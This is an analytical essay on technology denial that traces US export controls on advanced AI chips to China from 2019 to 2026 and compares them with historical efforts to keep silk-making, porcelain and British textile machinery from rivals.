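# Export controls on advanced chips as technology denial: historical precedents, success and overreach

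## What technology denial means and how the chip controls developed

Technology denial means withholding a technology from a rival to stop, slow or weaken the rival's use of it. Governments have tried it with silk, textile machinery and, during the Cold War, computers and machine tools. Since 2022 the most prominent case has been the United States' effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips from China. Governments now usually deny technology through export controls, which are legal rules that forbid sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad, or require a licence to do so. Much of the difficulty arises because most of the items at issue are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses. A government that wants to keep a chip from weapons designers usually has to keep it from many ordinary companies too.

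A tariff taxes imports, usually to protect a domestic industry or raise money, whereas a denial control restricts exports and loses the exporter a sale. Sanctions are closer to denial, but a government imposes coercive sanctions to make the target change its behaviour and is supposed to lift them when the target gives way. Denial does not require the target to change its behaviour. If a Chinese laboratory goes without a chip, the control has succeeded, whether or not Beijing changes any policy. A threat of sanctions can also succeed without anyone imposing them, while a threat of denial mostly gives the target notice to stockpile. Kilcrease (2026), in a study of American economic pressure for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives technology denial its own chapter, apart from embargoes, sanctions and trade coercion.

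In practice, one legal tool can serve both purposes. The first Trump administration barred the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from buying American products as punishment for breaking US sanctions on Iran and North Korea. It also cut off Huawei, a larger Chinese telecoms company, from American chip technology to keep Huawei's equipment out of 5G mobile networks around the world, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a *Texas National Security Review* article that compares the Cold War controls with the present ones. The Huawei measure is much closer to denial, because no apology or fine would have resolved the concern behind it.

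### Four possible aims

Whether a control has worked depends on what it was meant to do. *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, argues that countries imposing a denial regime have to measure it against their own objectives, stated or unstated. A government may want to stop the target from ever having the technology. It may want only to delay the target by lengthening the lead time (the time between the leader reaching a capability and a follower reaching it). It may settle for raising the target's costs, through smugglers' margins, duplicated research or factories that scrap much of what they make. Or it may accept that the target will have the technology and try to keep the target's version inferior.

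Controls can achieve one of these without another. A rich target may pay double for a technology but lose almost no time, and a target delayed by five years may still acquire it. Whether CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the communist states from 1949 to 1994, succeeded also depends on the aim. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that CoCom plainly failed if the goal was to prevent the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal. Whether it succeeded in preserving a Western lead in advanced military technology is less clear, because the lead lasted and the controls plausibly helped, but so did the weakness of the Soviet economy.

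American officials have moved between these aims. The goal of keeping rivals at least one technological generation behind in militarily significant goods and know-how dates back to the 1970s, according to Krige and Daniels (2023) in *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, dropped that goal in September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* (Sullivan, 2022), he said that the old "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, no longer suited the times. The country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. This policy aims at delay but has no stated target, and its success is hard to judge because no particular gap would count as enough or clearly count as failure.

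The same speech contained two of the other aims. Sullivan said the controls that the United States and its allies had placed on Russia earlier that year had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. By this account, Russia still had the equipment, but at higher cost and lower quality. He then presented export controls as a way to impose costs on adversaries and, over time, degrade their battlefield capabilities.

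### What an AI chip is and why developers need so many

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, so named because engineers first built them to draw images, which takes similar arithmetic. An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, and using the model means repeatedly multiplying its input by those weights. An ordinary processor could do the same arithmetic, but far too slowly to be useful.

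No single company makes such a chip from start to finish. Nvidia, in California, designs the best-known ones. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates them by building up the circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon. TSMC in turn depends on toolmakers, above all the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines use light to print the circuit patterns. ASML has for years been the only seller of the most advanced type. Each of these steps is a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that few suppliers can perform and that users cannot soon replace. Of the three companies, only Nvidia is American, and much of the US policy that follows is an attempt to govern the other two.

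Compute is the computing capacity a developer has for training or running models, and getting enough of it takes chips in bulk. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 operations, and each chip sustains 10^15 operations a second. One chip would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, while 20,000 chips kept fully busy would finish in about two months.

During training, a developer feeds a model vast amounts of data and repeatedly makes small adjustments to its weights to improve its output. The chips work on one problem together and exchange results constantly, so they need fast links between them. Running the finished model, called inference, computes an answer to each request without changing the weights. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but a popular service answers millions of people, and that work divides easily among chips that need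 little communication with each other. A developer with too few chips for training builds a smaller model or builds it later, while a shortage of chips for inference limits how many people can use the model or how quickly it responds.

The generation of chips a target can obtain matters as well as the number. Del Sozzo et al. (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describe rapid growth in the computing speed and memory performance of Nvidia's chips, and a need for computing power that is especially clear in training and inference for large models. A control that limits a target to this year's chips will therefore open a gap that widens without any further tightening, as long as the most advanced chips keep improving and the target cannot make its own. However, neither training nor inference requires the user to be near the hardware. A company can use a network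 to rent chips in a data centre in another country, which is known as remote access, and a rule that covers only shipments does not restrict it.

### How the licensing rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export can need a licence because of what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it or what the recipient will do with it. BIS defines the controlled chips by technical performance, so a sufficiently fast chip needs a licence whatever its brand. BIS decides on licence applications together with other government agencies.

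The agencies review licence applications either under a "presumption of denial", which means the applicant should expect a refusal, or case by case, which means they weigh each application. The policy also affects whether companies apply, because they tend not to seek licences they expect to be refused. When BIS moved one class of chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it forecast about 100 more applications a year for this reason.

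The obligation also applies after the first sale, to re-exports from one foreign country to another and to transfers within a country. For advanced chips, it also depends on who owns the buyer, so a supplier needs a licence to sell to a company headquartered in China even if the chips are delivered to Southeast Asia.

The controls also rely heavily on two other devices, the Entity List and the Foreign Direct Product Rule. The Entity List names foreign organisations that can receive controlled US items only under licence. It suits cases where the concern is a particular buyer, but that buyer may act through a company that BIS has not yet named. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. For example, a Taiwanese factory might make a chip for a Chinese customer. Neither party is American, and the chip never enters the United States. But if the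 factory used American tools or design software of the kinds the rule specifies, the chip falls under US export law and the factory needs a licence from BIS to ship it. Wilse-Samson, in *Foundations of Economic Statecraft*, describes the use of this rule in October 2022 as an effort to keep advanced chips made with US tools anywhere in the world from reaching Chinese firms.

Foreign manufacturers comply with this bold legal claim because they cannot easily run their factories without American equipment and software. If they could, Washington would be left with diplomacy. Krige and Daniels observe that the United States lacks a strong multilateral agreement of the kind CoCom provided, so it relies heavily on threats to deny technology to foreign firms that ignore its rules. They also note that the 2022 rules restricted Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories, in recognition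 that engineers have tacit knowledge, skill learned by practice that drawings and manuals do not fully convey.

### From Huawei to remote access, 2019 to 2026

The controls first targeted individual companies. In May 2019 BIS added Huawei to the Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell controlled American technology to the company.

On 7 October 2022 BIS moved from targeting companies to restricting a whole field, controlling exports to China of the most advanced chips, supercomputing and advanced chip-making tools. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) calls this a decisive shift because it directly targeted the computing infrastructure beneath leading AI systems. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip for the Chinese market that complied with the limits. In October 2023 BIS updated the 2022 rule through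 *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chip-making. In December 2024 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the reach of US law over foreign-made goods and revised the chip and equipment controls again.

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have set up a tiered licensing system for advanced chips worldwide and added a control on the weights of certain advanced AI models. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that industry and allied governments protested, and that in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule and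 would replace it. Even without the rule, according to BIS guidance (2026), an older licence requirement still applied to advanced chips for companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, wherever they took delivery.

BIS relaxed and then tightened the controls in 2026. In January it began allowing case-by-case review, under conditions, of exports to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, which it had previously presumed it would deny. Of the four aims, this looks like a step from delay towards inferiority, since China could now hope to buy good chips but not the best ones. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force from 19 November, requires licences for chips going to foreign data centres that rent out substantial computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The controls on shipping chips had taken four years to address this kind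 of renting. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. (It uses the term "Super Intelligence" chips, following an executive order that substitutes the phrase for "artificial intelligence".) BIS (2026) announced that the purpose was to prevent companies from getting round the existing restrictions through computing arrangements in third countries. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes this as closing a loophole.

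### A small yard with a high fence

The Biden administration called its approach "small yard, high fence", where the yard is the set of controlled technologies and the fence is the strictness of the controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the Biden-Harris Administration's National Security Strategy*, delivered five days after the October controls, Sullivan (2022) said that the idea had circulated in think tanks for years and that "we are now implementing it". He placed chokepoints for foundational technologies inside the yard. The following April, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (2023) rejected Beijing's charge of a "technology blockade", saying that the measures covered a "narrow slice of technology" and that trade with China in general would continue.

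The controls cover a narrow slice of products, but much more depends on those products. Krige and Daniels argue that the 2022 controls deliberately blur the line between military confrontation and economic competition, and Morrison Foerster describe the effort as limiting the compute available to Chinese companies for frontier AI with both military and civilian uses. BIS justifies the November 2026 rule by military and intelligence dangers such as weapons development and cyber-espionage. These descriptions can all be true. If the same model can write shopping advice and help design a weapon, no control on the chips can restrict the second use without restricting the first. In that case, the small yard is less reassuring than the phrase suggests, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* predicts that such yards will grow anyway.

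### What decides whether a control holds

A technology is easier to withhold if a capable engineer could not reproduce it from a description. An essay by the Takshashila Institution (2026) contrasts the barrier that supplier countries built around uranium enrichment after India's 1974 nuclear test with the American attempt in the 1990s to restrict strong encryption. The encryption controls collapsed because encryption is mathematics that any competent programmer can turn into code. A finished chip is hard to keep secret but fairly easy to withhold, because someone who takes one apart still lacks the factory needed to make more.

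The effectiveness of a control also depends on foreign availability, meaning whether the target can get an equivalent item from a supplier outside the control. The Takshashila essay reduces effectiveness to two variables, the share of the supply chain that the imposing country controls and the cooperation it can sustain with others. Krige and Daniels argue that controls are effective only if all producers comply. A control's effectiveness can change from one decade to the next. CISSM (2023), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, reviewed past dual-use controls and found that results depended on the international situation and how far the technology had already spread, as well as on the technology itself and the interests of those involved.

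Even when every supplier cooperates, there is some leakage, meaning that the target still gets the controlled item or the use of it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a simple model of leakage that was written for withheld AI models but also applies to chips. Suppose the target has several independent routes to a substitute, and route *j* succeeds at a constant average rate of λ_j per year. The target needs only one success, so the rates add up and the expected wait is 1/(λ_1 + λ_2 + …) years. With invented rates of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the expected wait is one year. Closing the largest route raises it to two and a half years, while closing the smallest adds only about six weeks. The model assumes that the other routes stay as they were. A real target that loses its best route will put more money and effort into the rest, so two and a half years probably overestimates the delay.

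The effect of technology denial depends as much on how the target uses the technology as on how it obtains it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet Union obtained a great deal of Western equipment but still fell behind because its economy could not absorb, spread or commercialise it. The article describes Chinese firms as successfully absorbing foreign technology and innovating with it. If so, the same amount of leakage undermines controls more than it did in the Cold War, and cutting those firms off may push them to build what they used to buy.

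Export controls also burden the country that imposes them, which loses sales, quarrels with allies and has to enforce the rules. These burdens tend to grow as the list of controlled items lengthens, while each addition may delay the target for less time. An extension becomes overreach when the burden it adds outweighs the benefit of the extra denial, and officials have to judge where that point lies before they can see how fast the target will catch up.

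## Keeping a production process secret: silk and porcelain

Long before governments issued export licences, a country could deny others a technology by selling the product and keeping the process at home. This works only if buyers cannot infer the method from the product, and silk cloth reveals little about how it is made. Around 30 BCE the Roman poet Virgil thought that the Seres, the "silk people" of the far east, gathered silk from leaves. About a century later Pliny the Elder still believed that they washed a white down off trees. Life World (2019), a Chinese popular science magazine, credits the Greek writer Pausanias with correcting the mistake in the mid-second century CE.

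To make silk, a foreign producer needed live silkworms and mulberry trees as well as the method. The best thread comes from *Bombyx mori*, a moth that Chinese farmers domesticated. Its larvae eat mulberry leaves and spin cocoons from a single filament, which is several thousand feet long according to Macmillan's *Global Trade*. Workers normally kill the insect before it breaks out as a moth so that they can reel (unwind) the filament in one piece. The need for live insects made silk harder to copy than a process that required only instructions, but it also made a leak hard to reverse, because each moth lays a great many eggs and a thief needed only one healthy batch.

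### How silkworms left China

Procopius of Caesarea, a Byzantine historian writing within a few years of the events, tells of monks who came from India to see the emperor Justinian. They had learned how to make silk while living in a country called Serinda. They said that the worms would not survive the journey but the eggs would. They then went back for eggs, brought them to Constantinople, hatched them under warm dung and fed the worms on mulberry leaves. *'Industrial espionage' of Justinian I (527-565)* (Maksymiuk, 2021) dates the meeting to 552 and the monks' return to 553 at the earliest.

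Theophanes of Byzantium, writing later in the same century, instead credits a single Persian, who carried the eggs from the land of the Seres in a hollow stem. Theophanes' book is lost, and the passage survives only because the patriarch Photios quoted it about three hundred years later. The familiar picture of monks with hollow canes combines the two accounts. Hunt (2022), in *Silk Worms Are Smuggled to the Byzantine Empire*, thinks the canes more likely held larvae, although Procopius' monks said that larvae could not be carried.

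The Chinese monk Xuanzang told another story in his *Great Tang Records on the Western Regions* of 646, about Khotan, an oasis kingdom in what is now Xinjiang. The ruler of an "eastern kingdom" refused to share his silkworms and ordered his frontier posts to let none out. The king of Khotan then asked for a princess in marriage, and his envoy warned her that if she wanted silk clothes, she would have to bring the means to make them. She hid silkworm eggs in her headdress, the only thing the guards did not dare to search.

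AHA (2024), a teaching resource from the American Historical Association, calls these tales legends "not rooted in historical reality". That seems too harsh on Procopius, a contemporary who reports nothing miraculous. Zanier (2020), in *The Silk Cycle in China and its Migration*, believes him. The story of the princess is harder to believe because Xuanzang was writing more than three centuries after silk-raising reached the region. At Niya, a settlement east of Khotan abandoned in the third century, the explorer Aurel Stein found mulberry trunks in 1901, and Chinese archaeologists later found mulberry leaves and a cocoon of the domesticated silkworm. A painted panel from another site near Khotan shows an attendant pointing at a lady's headdress. Wu (2023), in *Mapping Byzantine Sericulture in the Global Transfer of Technology*, takes the panel as a sign that the tale had a factual basis,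 but a picture painted centuries after the supposed events shows only that people in Khotan knew the tale.

Wu argues more convincingly that Justinian's silkworm eggs came from the area around Khotan. Sixth-century Chinese silk-raisers warmed their nurseries with fire and killed the insects with salt, sunlight or boiling water. Procopius instead mentions dung used for warmth, and Theophanes says that the worms "grew wings", which Wu takes to mean that the breeders let the moths emerge. Silk-raisers around Khotan also let the moths emerge, but this is weak evidence of a link, because anyone starting from a small batch of eggs would have to do so in order to breed more. Maksymiuk thinks the eggs came from Sogdiana, the merchant country around Samarkand, but Wu finds no good evidence of silkworms there before the eighth century. If either historian is right, the monks evaded no Chinese control,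 because the silkworm had left China long before.

### The supposed death penalty

Popular histories often say that China executed people for taking silkworms abroad. Infoplease's *silk* and City University of Hong Kong's *On the Road* make this claim, and History in the Margins' *From the Archives* (2025) says the penalty also covered mulberry seeds. None of them cites a law, and historians do not appear to have found one. Life World states that no dynasty of central China explicitly banned the export of silkworms to the west, even during the wars of the third to sixth centuries, when governments tightened control of the frontier markets.

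Chinese law did restrict other exports. *古代日本における禁物規定と鉄*, a comparison of Japanese and Chinese law by 武井 (Takei), describes Tang dynasty (618–907) statutes that banned frontier trade in prohibited goods and set special rules for iron. The Tang list includes brocade and several other silk fabrics, yak tails, pearls, gold, silver and iron, but not silkworms, their eggs or mulberry seed. The Tang Code of 653 does prescribe strangling, but for supplying foreigners with prohibited weapons. Private traders in ordinary goods faced penal servitude or exile. On this evidence, the Tang state restricted exports of silk cloth but not of silkworms, the reverse of the popular story. One likely reason is that bolts of silk served as money. Plenty of cloth still left through official channels, and a regulation quoted by Iwami lists the brocade, twill, plain silk and silk floss due to foreign envoys as gifts.

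Such a law could have existed even though no text of it is known. Much early Chinese law is lost, and Edwards, in *Imperial China's Border Control Law*, notes that the border rules of later dynasties are scattered across many compendia. Xuanzang's story describes a frontier ban but mentions no death penalty, and the "eastern kingdom" may have been another oasis state rather than China.

Some writers overstate the opposite case. *A history wrapped in pure silk* (Zhao, 2018), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reports the historian Sun Ji's view that Chinese governments actively promoted the spread of silk-making, but gives no document to support it. The article's more practical point is persuasive. People made silk all over the country, and its borders were porous, so a government could hardly have kept the method inside them.

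### Why silk-making spread slowly

Climate and skill probably slowed the spread of silk-making more than border guards did. Zanier points out that farmers in the monsoon climates of Korea and Japan could grow mulberries as low bushes and pick the leaves soon after planting. Farmers in the drier lands to the west needed full trees with deep roots, and these trees could not stand heavy picking for at least six to eight years and took another twenty to reach full size. Breeders also found that imported silkworms seemed to degenerate after a few years, so they kept sending for fresh eggs. Much of the work depended on tacit knowledge, so skilled people had to move or outsiders had to serve long apprenticeships.

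| Region | Earliest silk-raising | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | Twelfth century BCE, or by the end of the third century BCE | Life World gives the earlier date, which matches a legend about a Chinese exile; City University of Hong Kong gives the later one and credits Chinese immigrants |
| Japan | Between the first century BCE and the third century CE | The same two sources, which again disagree |
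| Khotan and nearby oases | By the third century CE | Cocoons and mulberry remains |
| Sogdiana and Merv, in Central Asia | Eighth or ninth century | Chinese and Arabic texts |
| Byzantium | Eggs around 553, established production by about the eleventh century | Procopius for the eggs, later texts for the industry |

Wu finds no solid evidence of silk-raising in the Byzantine Empire between the sixth century and the eleventh, and the empire relied heavily on imported raw silk until at least the tenth. The technique may partly explain this. A moth that breaks out of its cocoon ruins the continuous filament, so workers have to spin the fragments, much as they would wool, and get a rougher thread for more labour. If Wu is right that Byzantine breeders always let the moths out, Justinian obtained the insect with an inferior version of the process. Zanier guesses that the project either failed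 outright or continued with small amounts of poor silk.

### Persia's hold on the route, and what China lost

Justinian wanted the silkworm eggs so that Rome would depend less on Persia for silk. Maksymiuk distinguishes China's monopoly on producing silk from Persia's monopoly on importing it from the east and reselling it. Persia's advantage came from its position on the trade route rather than from a production secret. A treaty of 298 had made the frontier city of Nisibis the only place of exchange between the Roman and Persian empires. Rome held the city then, but lost it to Persia in 363. Before the monks arrived, Justinian had tried to bypass the Persians by sea with Ethiopian help.

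Byzantium also remained dependent on Persian trade after it obtained the silkworm eggs. Justinian's peace treaty with Persia in 562 still contained trade clauses, and in 568 his successor opened relations with the Turks, partly to avoid the Persian middlemen. Maksymiuk concludes that the episode broke the Far Eastern monopoly, but this is hard to reconcile with the centuries of imports that followed.

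China lost its silk monopoly but kept a large share of the market. Around 1300, according to Zanier, the weavers of Lucca in Tuscany, who made some of Europe's finest silks, got 70 to 80 per cent of their raw silk from Iran, Central Asia and China. In the middle of the nineteenth century China was still the world's leading producer of silk thread, followed by Italy. From the mid-eighteenth century Europeans, above all the French, sent experts to China to find out how its producers combined low cost with high quality, but the experts learned almost nothing they could use. By then China's advantage lay mostly in doing a well-known job cheaply and well, which spies could not copy. China did lose foreign business that it would otherwise have had to itself, but rivals took it only over many centuries.

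### Porcelain and independent discovery

Unlike silk, porcelain doesn't depend on a living creature, and Europeans worked out how to make it without stealing the method. True, or "hard-paste", porcelain combines kaolin, a white clay that holds its shape at high temperatures, with a crushed rock called china stone, which melts and fills the gaps with glass. Potters at Jingdezhen, in southern China, fired the mixture at about 1,300 degrees Celsius and exported the porcelain in enormous quantities. Europeans had plenty of finished pieces to examine, but firing had transformed the ingredients, making them hard to identify. Many European potters guessed that the translucency came from glass and mixed ground glass into their clay. The result, "soft-paste" porcelain, looked similar but was weaker and often sagged in the kiln.

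The breakthrough came in Saxony. Its ruler, Augustus the Strong, collected porcelain at ruinous expense and was holding captive a young alchemist, Johann Friedrich Böttger, who had claimed he could make gold. Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, a scholar who had spent years melting minerals with large burning lenses, steered Böttger towards ceramics. A laboratory note of January 1708 records mixtures of clay and alabaster that came out of the kiln white and translucent. Böttger reported success to Augustus in March 1709, and a royal factory opened in the castle at Meissen in 1710. The alabaster is good evidence that the Saxons discovered the process independently, since Jingdezhen's potters used china stone instead.

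A description of the Chinese method reached Europe slightly too late to help Meissen. François Xavier d'Entrecolles, a French Jesuit missionary, wrote two long letters in 1712 and 1722 about Jingdezhen's porcelain, drawing on Chinese books and on converts who worked in the trade. He named the two main ingredients and described the glazes, the kilns and the extreme division of labour. Publishers in Paris printed the first letter within a few years. French potters then knew what materials to look for but still had to find them, and the royal factory at Sèvres did not make hard-paste porcelain until around 1770, after the discovery of kaolin near Limoges.

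Augustus guarded Meissen's process more closely than any Chinese ruler is known to have guarded silk. He kept the work inside a castle, and Böttger gave the recipes for the paste and the glaze to different men. The secret still lasted less than a decade. Claudius du Paquier, an official in Vienna, recruited a Meissen enameller named Christoph Conrad Hunger in 1717, but Hunger did not know enough to produce porcelain. Samuel Stöltzel, a kiln master who did know enough, followed in early 1719, and Vienna made its first successful pieces that year. Du Paquier also obtained clay from the Saxon mine that supplied Meissen. Stöltzel returned to Meissen in 1720, reportedly after wrecking moulds and materials in Vienna, but the Vienna factory kept operating. By then Hunger had moved to Venice to help start another factory.

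China's porcelain trade, like its silk trade, continued after foreigners learned the production process. The English East India Company kept buying Chinese porcelain in bulk until 1791, about eighty years after the Meissen factory opened.

### Which processes stay secret

Of these secrets, silk production was kept by far the longest. Zanier dates the domestication of the silkworm to around 4000 BCE or earlier, so China had it to itself for perhaps four thousand years. But for most of that time, few people outside China were in a position to want it. Regular traffic with the Tarim Basin, where Khotan lies, began only in the second century BCE, and silkworms were there by the third century CE. In that direction, the monopoly therefore lasted at most five centuries under significant outside demand, and possibly far less. Jingdezhen kept its porcelain process secret through about two centuries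 of large-scale trade with Europe. Meissen kept its process secret for nine years, with rich courts a few days' travel away and eager to hire people who knew it.

Whether outsiders could succeed by experiment mattered more than the finished product, which revealed little in all three cases and so cannot explain the difference. A determined chemist with the right clay could work out how to make porcelain, and no guard at Jingdezhen could have prevented it. Silk required the silkworm, *Bombyx mori*, which experimenters in Constantinople could not have created.

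Secrecy lasts longest when a copier needs several things at once, such as a recipe, a scarce material and practised workers, and cannot get them all from one defector. The number of people who know the secret matters less. Millions of Chinese villagers could raise silkworms, but any one of them would have been of little use abroad without eggs and mature mulberry trees. At Meissen only a handful of people knew the process, so each of them was worth bribing. Hunger's failure in Vienna delayed competition for Meissen by about a year. Once the right worker could supply what was missing, the secret depended on keeping that worker at home. Saxony tried to do this by confining workers to a castle, and Britain later tried to do it by law.

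## Forbidding machines and skilled workers to leave: Britain from 1695 to 1843

Britain's first ban covered the stocking frame, a machine that knitted stockings and gloves much faster than a person with needles. By the 1690s some English frames had gone abroad, and in the *Taxation (No. 4) Act 1695* Parliament complained that foreigners were now making goods once made "in this Kingdome onely". From May 1696, anyone who loaded a frame, or part of one, onto a ship for export forfeited it and owed £40. Half the money went to the Crown and half to whoever informed and sued. Later acts kept the reward because the state had few officials to look for offenders.

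Parliament turned to skilled workers after John Law, the Scottish financier then taking charge of France's finances, recruited 200 to 300 people from Britain, counting wives and apprentices, for workshops in France. Under an act passed in 1719 (the statute books date it 1718), a recruiter faced a fine and prison at once, but a worker already abroad had six months to come home after a warning from the British ambassador or consul. Workers who failed to return in that time lost their property, the right to inherit and the standing of a British subject. Presumably the government wanted its workers back more than it wanted to punish them. In 1824 William Huskisson, president of the Board of Trade, told the House of Commons that the threat had instead kept workers abroad. Many emigrants would have come home when their trade went badly, he said, if they had not believed themselves outlawed.

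The table lists the main acts. The penalties for the acts from 1718 to 1786 mostly follow the government's summary in the London Gazette, which Luddite Bicentenary's *12th April 1814* (2014) transcribes.

| Act | What it covered | Penalty | Who enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1695 | Exporting stocking frames | Loss of the frame and £40 | Private informers, through the courts |
| 1718 | Enticing skilled workers abroad; practising or teaching a trade there | Recruiter: up to £100 and three months in prison. Worker who ignored a warning: loss of property and of a subject's rights | Magistrates and courts; ambassadors and consuls |
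| 1749 | Enticing workers in any manufacture; exporting tools for wool and silk | Recruiter: £500 per worker and a year in prison, doubled for a repeat offence. Exporter: £200 and the tools | Courts, customs officers and informers |
| 1774–1782 | Exporting cotton and linen machinery, with models and plans; calico printing | Much as in 1749 | As in 1749 |
| 1785–1786 | Exporting iron and steel tools, then equipment for paper, glass, pottery and leather | Much as in 1749 | As in 1749 |
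| 1824 | Emigration of skilled workers becomes legal | None | Nobody |
| 1825 | Exporting listed machines without a licence | Seizure | Board of Trade and customs officers |
| 1843 | Export of all machinery becomes legal | None | Nobody |

The government printed the 1814 notice within days of Napoleon's abdication, which reopened the Continent to British travellers. It had published a similar warning in The Gazette in July 1773, so ignorance of the law, or indifference to it, was already a problem then.

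Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws of this kind between 1695 and 1799. Parliament twice exempted the wire-toothed cards used to comb out wool, because making them for export created jobs in Britain.

In *To John Jay, 28 August 1785*, John Adams, then the American minister in London, copied out the new list of metalworking tools for the American Congress. The list runs from stamps and presses to engines for covering whips and ends with "any other Tool or Utensil whatsoever". That last phrase let customs officers stop any tool but gave them no guidance on which ones mattered. Adams was not much alarmed. He supposed that Americans could get the same tools in France or Germany, and he suggested that American academies collect them for their museums, as more profitable curiosities than shells or stuffed birds.

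### Catching recruiters, emigrants and crates

In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) reconstructed the enforcement of these laws from the papers of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of it. He found that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite officials' ingenuity. The Board had no police force, so it relied on magistrates, consuls, customs officers, and members of the public who held a grudge or hoped for a reward.

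Officials were most effective against recruiters, who had to approach several workers, any of whom might denounce them. In 1798 and 1799 the authorities prosecuted the businessman Lieven Bauwens and his British associates for luring workers to France. The recruits had believed they were going to Hamburg. The historian J. R. Harris, who studied French industrial espionage in eighteenth-century Britain, argues that the laws had some effect. He points to French agents who plainly feared arrest, and to relatives and recruits whom the authorities arrested.

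Stopping emigrants was much harder. Officers at the quayside had to tell skilled mechanics from labourers, and a mechanic could claim to be a labourer. About 100,000 people left Ulster alone for the United States between 1783 and 1812. Samuel Mearbeck told customs officers in Boston how he had got out of England with his cutlery tools. When they asked whether he had sworn a false oath, he quoted a comic poem that blamed whoever imposes an oath. Jeremy found few such cases in the records, but people who lied successfully would seldom appear there. When unemployed arms workers in Birmingham wanted to take their tools to America in 1812, the Board of Trade suggested that the government find them contracts at home, which was probably a better way to keep them than threatening them.

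Exporters could disguise a machine by taking it apart and sending the pieces separately, so a customs officer had to recognise a spinning machine in a crate of rollers and spindles. An officer kept half the proceeds when seized gowere auctioned, and one who knowingly let banned goods through lost his post and paid £100. But these incentives did not teach officers how to identify the parts. Hansard's *Exportation of machinery*, the record of a Commons debate in February 1841, includes the story of an exporter who shipped 500 "spiral cutters", which trimmed the nap of woollen cloth, as chaff cutters for farms and boasted about it. Customs officers had testified in 1824 that they could hardly tell banned machines from permitted ones, according to a speech by the radical MP Joseph Hume in Hansard.

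Informers filled some of the gap. In 1821 an Englishman in Lille wrote to the home secretary that someone in Nottingham was "continually sending Machines into this country", most recently one for making lace. In 1822 an informer known as "Bill", who was on the Board of Trade's books, reported that smugglers hid machinery in assorted packages and sent it to Rye, on the south coast, where fishermen took it across the Channel. Manufacturers, who had the most to lose, also watched exports, and Jeremy traces petitions from Birmingham and Manchester to the Manchester Chamber of Commerce. The Board therefore often knew the routes, but it could not guard the whole coast, and even in the main ports seizures were too few to worry exporters much.

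Smugglers' rates give some idea of the risk. In the 1841 debate, the Manchester MP Mark Philips quoted a pamphlet by the machine makers, which put the rates at 40 to 50 per cent of a machine's value for bulky items and 10 to 25 per cent for small ones, with an average of 25 per cent for the contents of a whole cotton mill. The machine makers wanted the ban repealed, so they had a reason to make smuggling sound routine. Emerson Tennent, a Belfast MP who was less sure about repeal, said in the same debate that foreigners paid 50 to 75 per cent above the English price, though his figure may include carriage and duty. According to a blog post on Jeremy's article, *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, exporters could also buy insurance against discovery.

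The buyers' governments also helped the smugglers. Hume said in 1825 that France charged 35 per cent duty on machinery that Britain allowed to be exported, but readily admitted a machine if the importer swore that it had been smuggled.

### What Holker, Slater, Cockerill and Lowell took with them

John Holker, a Lancashire man who had fought in the failed Jacobite rebellion of 1745, escaped to France and settled in Rouen in 1751. The French government wanted to bring its cotton industry up to English standards. Holker smuggled in Lancashire workers and some machinery, and he advised French ministers for more than 25 years. He wrote poor English, and his French was still limited in the 1770s, but he had experience of the trade and the contacts to recruit others who had it.

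Holker introduced both new English spinning machines to France. The spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves patented in 1770, let one person spin many threads at once by turning a wheel. Holker had jennies in France within a few years of the patent. Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, passed cotton between pairs of rollers, each pair turning faster than the last, to stretch the fibres before twisting them. The water frame needed water power, a mill and other machines to prepare the cotton.

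Philadelphia had spinning jennies by 1775. Joseph Hague, who had sailed from Liverpool the year before, built one there, and in April 1775 a local magazine printed a drawing and description of another, by Christopher Tully, which included several improvements on Hargreaves's patent. Hague broke no law by emigrating, because Pennsylvania was still a British colony. The jenny spread about as fast to France, where British law forbade skilled workers to go, as to Pennsylvania, where they could go legally. The ban seems to have made little difference to the spread of this simple wooden machine.

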